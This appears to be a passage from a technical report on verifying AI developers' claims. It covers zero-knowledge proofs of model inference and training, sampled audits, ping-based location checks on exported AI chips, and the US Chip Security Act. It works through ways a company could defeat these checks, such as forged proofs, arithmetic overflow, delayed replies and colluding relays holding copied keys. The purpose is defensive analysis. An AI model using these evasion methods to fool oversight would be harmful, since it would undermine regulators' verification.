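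3. **Multiply and add.** 5 × 4 = 20. 94 × 2 = 188, which leaves 91 after subtracting 97. Then 20 + 91 = 111, which leaves 14. This matches the ordinary sum, 20 − 6.
4. **Rescale.** Both factors were 10 times too large, so 14 stands for 0.14. To return to the original scale, the company has to divide by 10 and round, which the field can't do directly. It instead supplies a quotient *q* and a remainder *r* that satisfy 14 + 5 = 10*q* + *r*. Adding 5 makes the result round to the nearest whole number. Here *q* = 1 and *r* = 9.
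5. **Look up.** The remainder *r* must appear in a table of the numbers 0 to 9. The pair (*q*, *y*) must appear in a table of the ReLU function, which lists (−4, 0), (−3, 0) and so on up to (4, 4). The row for *q* = 1 gives *y* = 1, so the layer's output is 0.1.

With inputs of 0.1 and 0.6, the sum would be −13 and *q* would be −1, and the ReLU table would give 0.

The tables also prevent cheating. Suppose the company wants to claim a false output of 0.4. It could choose *q* = 4 and *r* = 76, since 10 × 4 + 76 = 116, which leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 97, and the equation requires 14 + 5 = 19. Only the check against the first table would fail, because 76 is not between 0 and 9.

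Large sums are another danger. Weights of 0.9 and 0.3 with inputs of 0.9 and 1.0 give 81 + 30 = 111, which also leaves a remainder of 14. The proof would then certify an output of 0.1 when the true answer is 1.1. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for models of about 30 billion parameters, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and proves limits on every quantity so that no sum can wrap around. Solberg also built forgeries that exploited missing limits and confirmed that the finished verifier rejected them.

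A proof about a language model needs the same components in much larger numbers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) expresses matrix products and additions as equations, and uses lookup tables for functions that are hard to express that way, such as exponentials and inverse square roots.

### Turning the equations into a short proof

The small layer produced four equations: one for each product, one for the sum and one for the rescaling. Let *e*₁ to *e*₄ be the differences between their two sides, which should all be zero. The verifier can test all four at once by choosing a random number ρ and asking whether

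*e*₁ + *e*₂ρ + *e*₃ρ² + *e*₄ρ³ = 0

If any difference is not zero, at most three of the 97 possible values of ρ satisfy this equation, because a polynomial of degree three has at most three roots. A false proof could therefore pass with a probability of about 3%. This is too high, so Solberg draws the random numbers from an extended field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. The chance of accepting a false proof is then about 1 in 2¹⁰³, counting the extra work a forger must do for each attempt.

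The verifier can't calculate the differences itself because they depend on the secret weights. The *sumcheck* procedure reduces the question, one random number at a time, to a question about the committed values at a single random point. For a whole network, the procedure works backwards from the last layer, reducing a claim about each layer's output to a claim about that layer's weights and the previous layer's output, until it reaches the input, which the verifier knows. The prover then opens its commitment to the weights at the points where claims remain.

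The lookups have a similar test. If *vᵢ* are the values looked up, *t* the entries in the table and *mₜ* the number of times the prover used each entry, then at a random point α

Σ 1/(α − *vᵢ*) = Σ *mₜ*/(α − *t*)

A value that isn't in the table adds a term on the left with no match on the right. But if that value occurred exactly *p* times, its *p* equal terms would sum to zero in the field. The longest proof for Solberg's main test model needs 7.2 × 10¹¹ lookups, over 300 times *p*, so Solberg splits them into groups smaller than *p* and tests each group separately.

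The prover turns the exchange into a single file by deriving each random number from a hash of everything it has written so far. To hide the witness, the prover must also add random masks to the values it opens. Solberg has not implemented this step, so the proofs in *Sable* are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. For now, the system suits models whose weights are already public.

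### Proofs about a model's answers

Early systems were slow, even on small models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that the ZKML system took about an hour to prove one inference by an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. zkLLM, from 2024, proved 2,048 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds.

The table compares zkLLM with two systems from 2026. The zkLLM figures come from tests by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The FlashProve figures come from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

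| System | Model and length of text | Prover time | Proof size | Verifier time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (about 17 billion active per token); 1,024 tokens | 9 s, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion; 4,096 tokens | 93 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |
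| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion; 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 362 MB | 40 s | No |

FlashProve and Sable each ran on one GPU, but of different types. Their overheads relative to ordinary inference are similar. FlashProve used about 72 times the GPU time of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and 94 times at the heaviest load. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own program for running the converted model, or about 90 times as long as a faster commercial-style setup. Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at rental prices.

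FlashProve and Sable prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a given text. An optional mode covers every token in a reply but applies a looser test, and neither mode checks random sampling. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the point where it stops. If tokens are sampled at random, the random numbers come from a seed that depends on the client's nonce, so that a company can't generate many replies and prove the most convenient one.

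Start-ups claim comparable speeds. Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model, but Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that the company has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that the company calls its benchmarks alpha results.

### The proved model is a rounded copy

Rounding affects the evidence more than the small example suggests. Solberg found that the converted Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so a model can choose different tokens and still score about the same.

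Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, for FlashProve, none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the converted model's first choice at every position. Solberg quotes Anthropic's finding that the original and converted versions disagree at 7% to 9% of positions. If the disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times at the 7% rate, so the result is expected. An honest company could therefore fail the strict check every time.

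A company that wants to prove its answers has to serve the converted model to its customers. Solberg's program for serving the converted model generated text as fast as a standard 8-bit version for one user, and at 79% of that speed for 32 users at once. Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to prove answers from ordinary models without converting them. The claim comes from one independent researcher, the proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has not yet proved that one part of the system is zero-knowledge.

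### Applying this to fact (c)

Suppose test T consists of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each fitting in 1,024 tokens with a one-token answer. FlashProve's default mode proves this kind of answer. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 would need about 2.6 hours to produce the proofs. They would take up 19 GB, and the regulator would need less than five hours to check them. For a short test of a converted model, the grade of "requires R&D" in *Beyond Training* now looks too cautious.

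A TEE can keep the test questions secret from the company, but a zero-knowledge proof can't, because the company has to run the model on them itself. Liang and colleagues therefore have the company commit to its weights before the auditor chooses the questions. This prevents the company from training the model on them beforehand, but the regulator needs a new set for every test.

The design also replaces 1,000 separate proofs with a single proof about the total score. The auditor could use it to compare errors between two groups of people, or to look for signs that the model memorised a particular text. For a 13-billion-parameter model processing 512 tokens, proving the main operations separately took 131 seconds, and checking those proofs took less than half a second. These timings don't cover a complete proof.

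The claim also has to name the commitment that the proof system uses for the converted weights, because a plain hash *h* of the original weights doesn't match it. FlashProve's commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests before the company has to make a new one. The regulator would then need evidence that the old and new commitments are to the same weights.

### Folding a training run into one proof

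To prove a training step, the company has to prove that it correctly computed the model's predictions, how much each weight should change, and the updated weights. A training run is a chain of such steps, so if the company proved each one separately, the regulator might have to check a million proofs.

*Recursion* reduces them to one. Let *Wₜ* be the weights after step *t*. The proof πₜ establishes two things together:

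- applying the declared training rule to *Wₜ*₋₁ and the next batch of data gives *Wₜ*;
- the company holds a proof πₜ₋₁ for *Wₜ*₋₁ that the verifier would accept.

For the second statement, the company writes the verifier's program as equations and proves that it ran the program and got the answer "accept". The last proof therefore shows that every earlier proof was accepted, so the regulator only has to check the last one and confirm that the chain started from the declared weights and used the committed data.

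Kaizen, published in 2024, applied this idea to neural networks. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) notes that an earlier system was practical only for simple statistical models such as logistic regression. According to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), Kaizen's prover was 43 times faster and used 224 times less memory than other recursive schemes. The same technique can shrink proofs about a model's answers, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) used it to keep proofs for a DeepSeek model at a constant size.

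Recursion makes the file smaller but adds to the prover's work, because the company has to prove each check as well as every step. Solberg estimates that proving the hash calculations in a check would take about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the time for the original proof. The estimate leaves out the rest of the verifier's arithmetic, which Solberg has not yet converted into equations.

### What a proof of a whole run would cost

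Researchers have measured the cost of single training steps on a range of models.

| System | Model | Prover time per step |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters, batches of 64 | Under 1 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | OPT, 13 billion parameters, training only a small adapter | About 250 s |

The first figure comes from *zkDL* (2023), the second from Liang and colleagues, and the third from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. The gap between zkDL and Kaizen is large partly because zkDL ran on a GPU and combined many steps in one proof, while Kaizen folds its proofs together recursively.

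Multiplying these times by the length of a run gives a rough cost. The image classifiers that Jia and colleagues replayed took 78,000 steps each. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps would take more than two years:

78,000 × 15 minutes ≈ 812 days

Fine-tuning is more manageable. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 1,000 steps would take 69 hours on one A100 GPU, and the company could divide the steps among several GPUs. Proving a million steps would take nearly eight years of GPU time. A large training run with that many steps would take far longer, because it changes all of the model's weights instead of a small adapter and processes much more text at each step.

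The company's 10,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate, reported by Baker and colleagues, that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. On the same chips, the proof would take about 40,000 years.

Recent progress with inference suggests that this could fall a long way. If proofs of training took 72 to 94 times as much computing time as the training itself, as FlashProve's proofs do for inference, the 10,000 chips would need about six or seven years. Nobody has demonstrated proofs of training this efficient, and even six or seven years would be too long for a company that trains a new model every year.

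Specialised chips might reduce the cost further, but there is little evidence yet. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reviewed twenty hardware designs for producing proofs and found that only three reported a test on a machine-learning model. All three tests used convolutional networks, an older type of model used mainly for images.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof about inference shows that the committed model gave a particular output for a particular input. A valid proof about training shows that applying the declared rule to the committed data produced the committed weights. Like an attested test, neither proof shows that the company uses those weights for all its customers.

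The proof also doesn't show whether the input was genuine or accurate. Allen and colleagues make this point about trusted computing in general, which can show that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that it rained. In the running case, a company could commit to training data with forged licences or false labels and still produce a valid proof of training. The proof would not rule out a second training run for which the company produced no proof.

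A proof system's software can contain a mistake even if its mathematics is sound. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's security properties. According to Help Net Security, the team does not promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. A regulator should therefore use a verifier that someone other than the company has examined, as it would with a test program in a TEE.

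FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about the weights. Anthropic left protection against this out of the current version, but it could reduce the risk by releasing all its proofs at fixed times.

### Compared with a trusted execution environment

A TEE reduces throughput much less, by at most 7.5% in NVIDIA's test. If the company instead attached a FlashProve proof to every answer, its 10,000 chips would serve only as many customers as about 105 to 137 chips normally do.

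Zero-knowledge proofs take extra computation, but their security doesn't depend on the hardware. An extracted attestation key doesn't help anyone forge a proof, so the regulator doesn't need seals, cameras, a neutral site or trust in the chip maker. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

For fact (c), a regulator could reasonably use both a TEE and a zero-knowledge proof. A TEE at a neutral site can run a long test with secret questions, and a zero-knowledge proof can cover a short public test without anyone moving the weights. To cheat on both tests, a company would have to defeat two unrelated kinds of protection.

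### Proving only a sample

Many of the designs that need less computation prove only part of the work. In the simplest, which applies to answers, the company signs every answer it gives, and the regulator, posing as a customer, collects some and later demands proofs for a few of them. Proving one answer in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the company's GPU time. If the company had used another model for 1% of its answers, the regulator would have a 95% chance of catching it by demanding proofs for 300 random answers. This works only if the company can't tell which answers the regulator will pick, and if it serves the converted model.

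A verifier could also ask for proofs of only some layers. *NanoZK* (2026) splits each layer into two parts with separate proofs of 3.2 to 3.7 kB, whatever the model's width. Its proving times for a GPT-2-sized model are projections from smaller tests. Checking a few layers is much weaker than checking a few answers, because a company can change a model's behaviour by altering a single layer. A verifier that checked eight of a model's 64 layers at random would miss a single altered layer 87.5% of the time.

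Anchuri and colleagues sample individual neurons instead. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and then reveals the values along a randomly chosen path through the network. The client checks them in 12 milliseconds. This is much faster than zkLLM, which takes 388 seconds, but the guarantee is only statistical. The provider also has to reveal the weights along the path, so a company with secret weights could tolerate only a limited number of checks.

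For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only the steps that an auditor challenges. Their plan works like this:

1. Before training, the company commits to its data, its starting weights and a private description of the model.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. A device on the network separately hashes the traffic between servers.
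3. An auditor signs the record so that nobody can change it, and only then chooses which steps to challenge.
4. The company repeats a challenged step on its own GPUs. It then proves that a random sample of the results matches both the published hashes and the rules of the GPU's own arithmetic.

The company repeats the step itself, so it doesn't have to give an outsider the weights or the data, which a replay would require. The proof also covers the arithmetic that GPUs actually use, so the company doesn't have to train a rounded copy. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the plan would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, not counting the cost of the proofs. Most of the increase would come from making the calculations exactly repeatable.

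These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a working demonstration to take about three years. The plan does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Many of today's largest models are mixture-of-experts models.

The plan also requires some of the trust in hardware that zero-knowledge proofs were supposed to remove. Without the device on the network, the company could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place. The regulator therefore has to install its own device in the data centre or rely on a network card that attests to its own firmware. The device can monitor only traffic between servers, not what passes between GPUs inside one.

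Storage limits how late the regulator can issue a challenge. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 GB, and under the plan the company keeps only the weights from the last 100 steps, or 81 TB. If a step took 30 seconds, the company would delete each set of weights after 50 minutes. To answer later challenges, it would have to keep permanent checkpoints and recreate the missing steps exactly.

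Proofs could also settle disputes. In Arun and colleagues' procedure, a referee recomputes the one operation in dispute. If the company proved that operation in zero knowledge instead, the referee would not need to see the numbers. The proof would cover one operation rather than the whole run, so the computation needed to produce it would hardly matter. But this works only when someone else has repeated the training and can object to the result, and that person needs the company's data.

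## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

The regulator can check fact (b), that the company's chips are in a permitted country, by timing how long each chip takes to answer a challenge. Signatures and zero-knowledge proofs don't show where a chip is, but a quick answer shows that the chip is close to the server that challenged it, because nothing travels faster than light. Policy writers call this method *ping-based location verification*, after the "ping" engineers use to test a network connection.

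Interest in the method comes mainly from the United States, which has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because investigators know only about the smuggling they have detected. The true total is twice the known one if half the smuggling is hidden, and ten times if 90% is. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. In October 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), US authorities arrested a man on suspicion of sending China more than $300 million worth of GPU servers with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

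### The distance bound

The check has three steps:

1. A server at a known place notes the time and sends the chip a fresh nonce.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its attestation key and returns the signature.
3. The server notes the time again and checks the signature. The difference between the two times is the round-trip time, *t*.

If the chip is at distance *d*, the signal has covered at least 2*d*. At speed *v* it can cover no more than *vt*. So 2*d* ≤ *vt*, which gives

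*d* ≤ *vt*/2

No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. Light in glass fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second.

| Round-trip time | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance by any route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

A regulator that expects cheating is safer using the right-hand column. Radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light, and some trading firms already send prices by microwave because it is faster than fibre. A company with enough at stake could do the same. The fibre column is reasonable when the verifier knows the route, or when the likely cheat is a reseller who would not build a chain of radio masts.

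In practice, *t* also includes delays from cable detours, router queues and the time the chip takes to sign. The verifier can measure only the total, so each millisecond of signing widens the fibre bound by 100 km. If signing took 20 ms, the verifier couldn't rule out that a chip in the next room was 2,000 km away. Subtracting the usual signing time is risky, because a company that had copied the key to a faster computer could sign sooner and reply from farther away than the calculated bound.

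A better solution is to move the signature out of the timed exchange. In the *distance-bounding* protocols that Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced in 1993, the device answers the challenge with a very simple operation on a secret it has already fixed, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards. The chip has to keep that secret from the computer around it until the exchange is over, or the company could pass the secret to an accomplice closer to the server.

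The delays that the verifier can't account for determine how accurate the check can be. To place a chip to within 20 miles, or 32 km, they must add up to no more than

2 × 32 km ÷ 200,000 km per second ≈ 0.3 ms

For 20 km, the allowance falls to 0.2 ms.

The rewritten claim (b) allowed only 1 ms, which is tight for an honest company. Suppose its data centre is 50 km from the server and the cable between them is 80 km long. The round trip through the fibre takes 0.8 ms, leaving 0.2 ms for all the routers and the chip's response. The regulator could move the server closer. It could also allow 2 ms, but that would double the radius to 300 km.

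Repeating the measurement helps because congestion varies from moment to moment. Each reply sets its own upper limit on the distance, so the verifier can send a hundred nonces and keep only the fastest reply.

### Why a chip can look farther away but not nearer

A fast answer proves that the key is nearby, because the company can't sign the nonce before it arrives or send a signal faster than light. A slow answer proves very little, since the company can hold an answer back, and distance, a busy network or a faulty machine can also cause a delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* similarly describes the method as a way to rule out that the chip is farther away than a certain distance.

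The usefulness of this check depends on how far the server is from the country to be ruled out. In its 2024 proposal, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considered telling chips in Japan from chips in China. Tokyo is more than 1,000 km from the nearest Chinese territory, so an answer to a server in Tokyo within about 6.6 ms rules out China even at the strict limit. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to answer a server there within 0.9 ms to rule out China. No realistic delay check could tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait.

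Several servers, often called *landmark servers*, can narrow the area. Suppose two of them are 500 km apart and each receives an answer from the chip in 3 ms. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 300 km of both, where the two circles of that radius overlap. This region is 100 km wide and about 330 km long, and covers about 22,500 km², compared with 283,000 km² for either circle alone. A third server to one side would shorten it. The regulator also learns more precisely where the data centre is with each extra server.

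The verifier must treat each delay as an upper limit on the chip's distance from a server, not as a measurement of that distance. If the declared site is 400 km from each of two servers but the chip is 300 km from both, the company can make the delays fit the declared site by holding each answer back by 1 ms. Placing servers on all sides of the site prevents this trick, because any move away from the site takes the chip farther from at least one server, and the company can't speed up the answer to that server. Added delay also enlarges the area in which the chip might be, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that an implausibly large area is a reason for suspicion.

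### How it compares with inspections and declarations

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares ways to check where exported chips are. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise describes five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory-management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and signal delay.

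Of the methods assessed, only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. This counts against schemes that rely on the owner's records, since the owner may be smuggling the chips.

They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of the two remaining methods, inspections and signal delay. Signal delay found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on a single assumption about prices or the number of smuggled chips, but it still depends on the model's assumptions about how smugglers behave. Feldgoise himself says that signal delay has serious limitations, that its deterrent effect is unknowable, and that inspections remain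 useful for following up suspicious cases.

El Español reports CSET's conclusion that even under the best conditions, a delay check could hardly locate a chip to better than about 20 km. That would usually be enough to detect that a chip had moved from Singapore to China, but not to tell which of two data centres in the same region it was in.

IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* also preferred signal delay, mainly because it is harder to fake than GPS. A GPS receiver relies on whatever signals reach its antenna, and the company controls the building the antenna is in, so it could feed the receiver false ones. IAPS judged delay precise enough for export controls, though much less precise than GPS, and recommended combining the checks with a central chip registry. It estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several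 years, which is the price of about 33 H100s at $30,000 each. Sending inspectors to look into chips that failed the check would add to that cost.

There is less evidence from real hardware. Transformer reports a demonstration on H100 chips. TRT World reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had privately shown an optional software feature that estimates a chip's location from its communication delays with NVIDIA's own servers. The start-up Lucid Computing is working on what El Español calls sovereignty certificates, which are signed statements of where a device was at a given moment. A demonstration with a willing operator shows that a chip can respond fast enough to be useful, but it doesn't test whether an operator with physical access to the chip could make it appear to be somewhere else.

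Other remote checks on a chip are easier to stage than a timing check. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares on-site and video inspections on cost and how easily the owner could stage them. Video saves the inspector a trip, but the person holding the camera chooses what to show. One way to combine the methods would be to time every chip each week and send inspectors only where the timing casts doubt on a chip's reported location.

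### Copied keys and colluding machines

Signal delay shows the location of whatever holds the key, which is not necessarily the chip. If the company copies a chip's attestation key, it can ship the chip to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to send validly signed answers on time. One computer could hold thousands of copied keys, so the difficulty is in extracting them. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 1,000 chips would have to extract 1,000 keys.

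More servers would not solve this problem. Suppose two servers are 800 km apart and the company claims that its chip is halfway between them. The servers time their challenges to reach that point together, and the correct answer depends on both. The company puts one accomplice 100 km west of the point and another 100 km east, and gives both of them the key. The signals travel through fibre, so each 100 km takes 0.5 ms:

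1. The western accomplice intercepts the western challenge 0.5 ms before it would have reached the claimed site. The eastern accomplice intercepts the eastern challenge at the same moment.
2. Each forwards a copy to the other, 200 km away. The copies arrive 1 ms later, so both accomplices have both challenges 0.5 ms after an honest chip would have had them.
3. Each computes the answer and sends it to the nearer server, which is 300 km away instead of 400. The shorter trip saves 0.5 ms, and the answers arrive exactly on time.

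The servers receive the same signals they would have received from an honest chip, even though there is nothing at the claimed site. Nishanth Chandran, Vipul Goyal, Ryan Moriarty and Rafail Ostrovsky, who called this field *position-based cryptography*, proved in 2009 that no protocol relying only on timed ordinary (non-quantum) messages can exclude a group of colluding machines that share all their secrets, whatever mathematical problem the protocol uses. Later researchers found that colluders with enough shared entanglement can also defeat protocols that use quantum messages, though the amount of entanglement needed may be impractical.

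The theorem matters less if the key can't leave the chip. The accomplices in the example need to sign in two places at once, which they can't do if the chip holds the only copy of its key. The check is therefore about as strong as the chip's protection of its key. The 2025 attacks that reached attestation keys in servers targeted the CPU, so the verifier should time an answer that only the GPU can give. If it timed the CPU instead, a company that had extracted the CPU's key could answer from anywhere.

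Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by small physical differences instead of stored keys. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and a smuggler can't copy these differences to another machine as easily as a key. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. El Español describes an experiment that used such differences to produce unique identifiers for H200 chips.

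A fingerprint check would need to work on a much larger scale before a regulator could depend on it. In the running case, an error rate of 1% would misidentify 100 of the 10,000 chips. Heat and age change how a chip behaves, so the verifier would need to show that the fingerprint still identifies the chip despite both. The chip would also need to produce its fingerprint quickly, because taking 10 ms inside the timed exchange would increase the fibre bound by 1,000 km.

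### Chips that do not answer

A chip that is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet can't report its location, as El Español notes. This is normal for spare chips, but it is also true of smuggled chips whose new owners keep them from responding to location checks.

A chip's silence is therefore a reason to look further, but not evidence of smuggling. Suppose an exporter has sold a million chips and 2% of them are silent in an ordinary month because of repairs, storage and network faults. The loss of another 1,000 to smugglers would hardly show among those 20,000 silent chips. It would be noticeable if the exporter sorted the chips by buyer and found one reseller whose entire order of 1,000 had never responded. Sorting them this way would require a registry like the one IAPS recommends.

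The 200 silent chips in the running case are easier to deal with. The company says they are in its building, so an inspector can go there and ask to see them. This would distinguish a broken chip on a shelf from a chip in another country. The regulator could set a deadline for the company to get each silent chip working or show it to an inspector.

Signal delay can't show who is using a chip, even if it confirms that the chip is in the right city. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running regional services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The delay would be the same in either case. Lawmakers have to address remote use through separate rules about who may rent the chips. The example shows that location isn't proof of lawful use,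 but a location check can still reveal an export violation, since moving a chip out of the permitted country breaks the rules whoever is using it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill covered export classes 3A090 and 4A090, which include advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The possible safeguards included export certificates, periodic location checks with a server, and software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

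The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman, who has no legal training, quotes its main clauses in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a seller exports or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure.

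According to Rehman, any of about four kinds of mechanism would satisfy the law, and Commerce would choose among them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals, and calls ping-based signals the toughest. A company attestation here is presumably the firm's own declaration, not a report signed by a chip. The act could therefore take effect without anyone timing a signal. For example, Commerce could accept inventory tools, which the CSET study found insufficiently secure. CSET recommends that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, initially accept any method that meets all four of its criteria.

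Inspections under the bill would be "periodic", and Rehman objects that they wouldn't have to be random or at short notice. A company that knows the date can prepare, for instance by borrowing chips to fill empty racks.

The March version also gave the government more time than the original. The last column of the table assumes the act becomes law in December 2026.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
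|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting failed checks | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms on new exports | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

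These dates are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. The average AI chip is unlikely to stay at the frontier for the four years that the last row allows.

The March version's reporting rule handles chips that stop responding better than the original did. It requires a report whenever a mechanism fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a prohibited destination. That would eventually include a chip that stops responding, whereas the original required credible evidence that something was wrong. The change also affects privacy, because the government would receive more reports, some without such evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location data would stay with companies unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Another clause that Rehman cites would allow Commerce to keep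 a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip.

Critics have also compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked NVIDIA whether location features could act as a backdoor, which NVIDIA denies. A delay check doesn't need a backdoor. The chip signs a random number, which doesn't let the server read the chip's memory or switch it off. But the software that carries out the check could contain flaws or do more than its makers disclose, so a buyer abroad would want to inspect it.

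The main industry objection is feasibility. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who sponsors the House bill with the Republican Bill Huizenga, gave a different account in November. According to Newsroom America, which relayed an interview in MIT Technology Review, NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to journalists' requests to confirm the story.

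Foster wants the bill to pass, and his is the only available account of what was said, but NVIDIA's own products support it. The company had privately shown its delay-based feature before the association called such requirements untested, and its Fleet Intelligence software can now track where processors are. The association may still be partly right, because adding a location feature for willing customers is much easier than building one that smugglers can't defeat, and no public test has shown that anyone has built one that secure.

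The bill's sponsors have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November that the Senate version included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to China. Support had grown amid scrutiny of NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over possible diversion of chips to China. President Trump had not endorsed the three bills.

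On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bills in the final package. The journalist Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that the bills had changed little. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, so its deadlines may differ from those in the table. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it.

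If the bill becomes law, Commerce will make the most important decision for location checks, which is what counts as reliable verification. Foster already plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

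## Vendor-operated attestation services and the linking of devices

A firmware check doesn't reveal the company's weights or prompts, but NVIDIA usually learns that the check took place because it runs the servers that supply reference values, report revoked certificates and, in the simplest arrangement, check the evidence. Each GPU also has a permanent certificate, so NVIDIA could tell that two attestations came from the same device, a property called *linkability*. It could then join the records of separate checks into a history of that GPU.

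### What NVIDIA sees during one check

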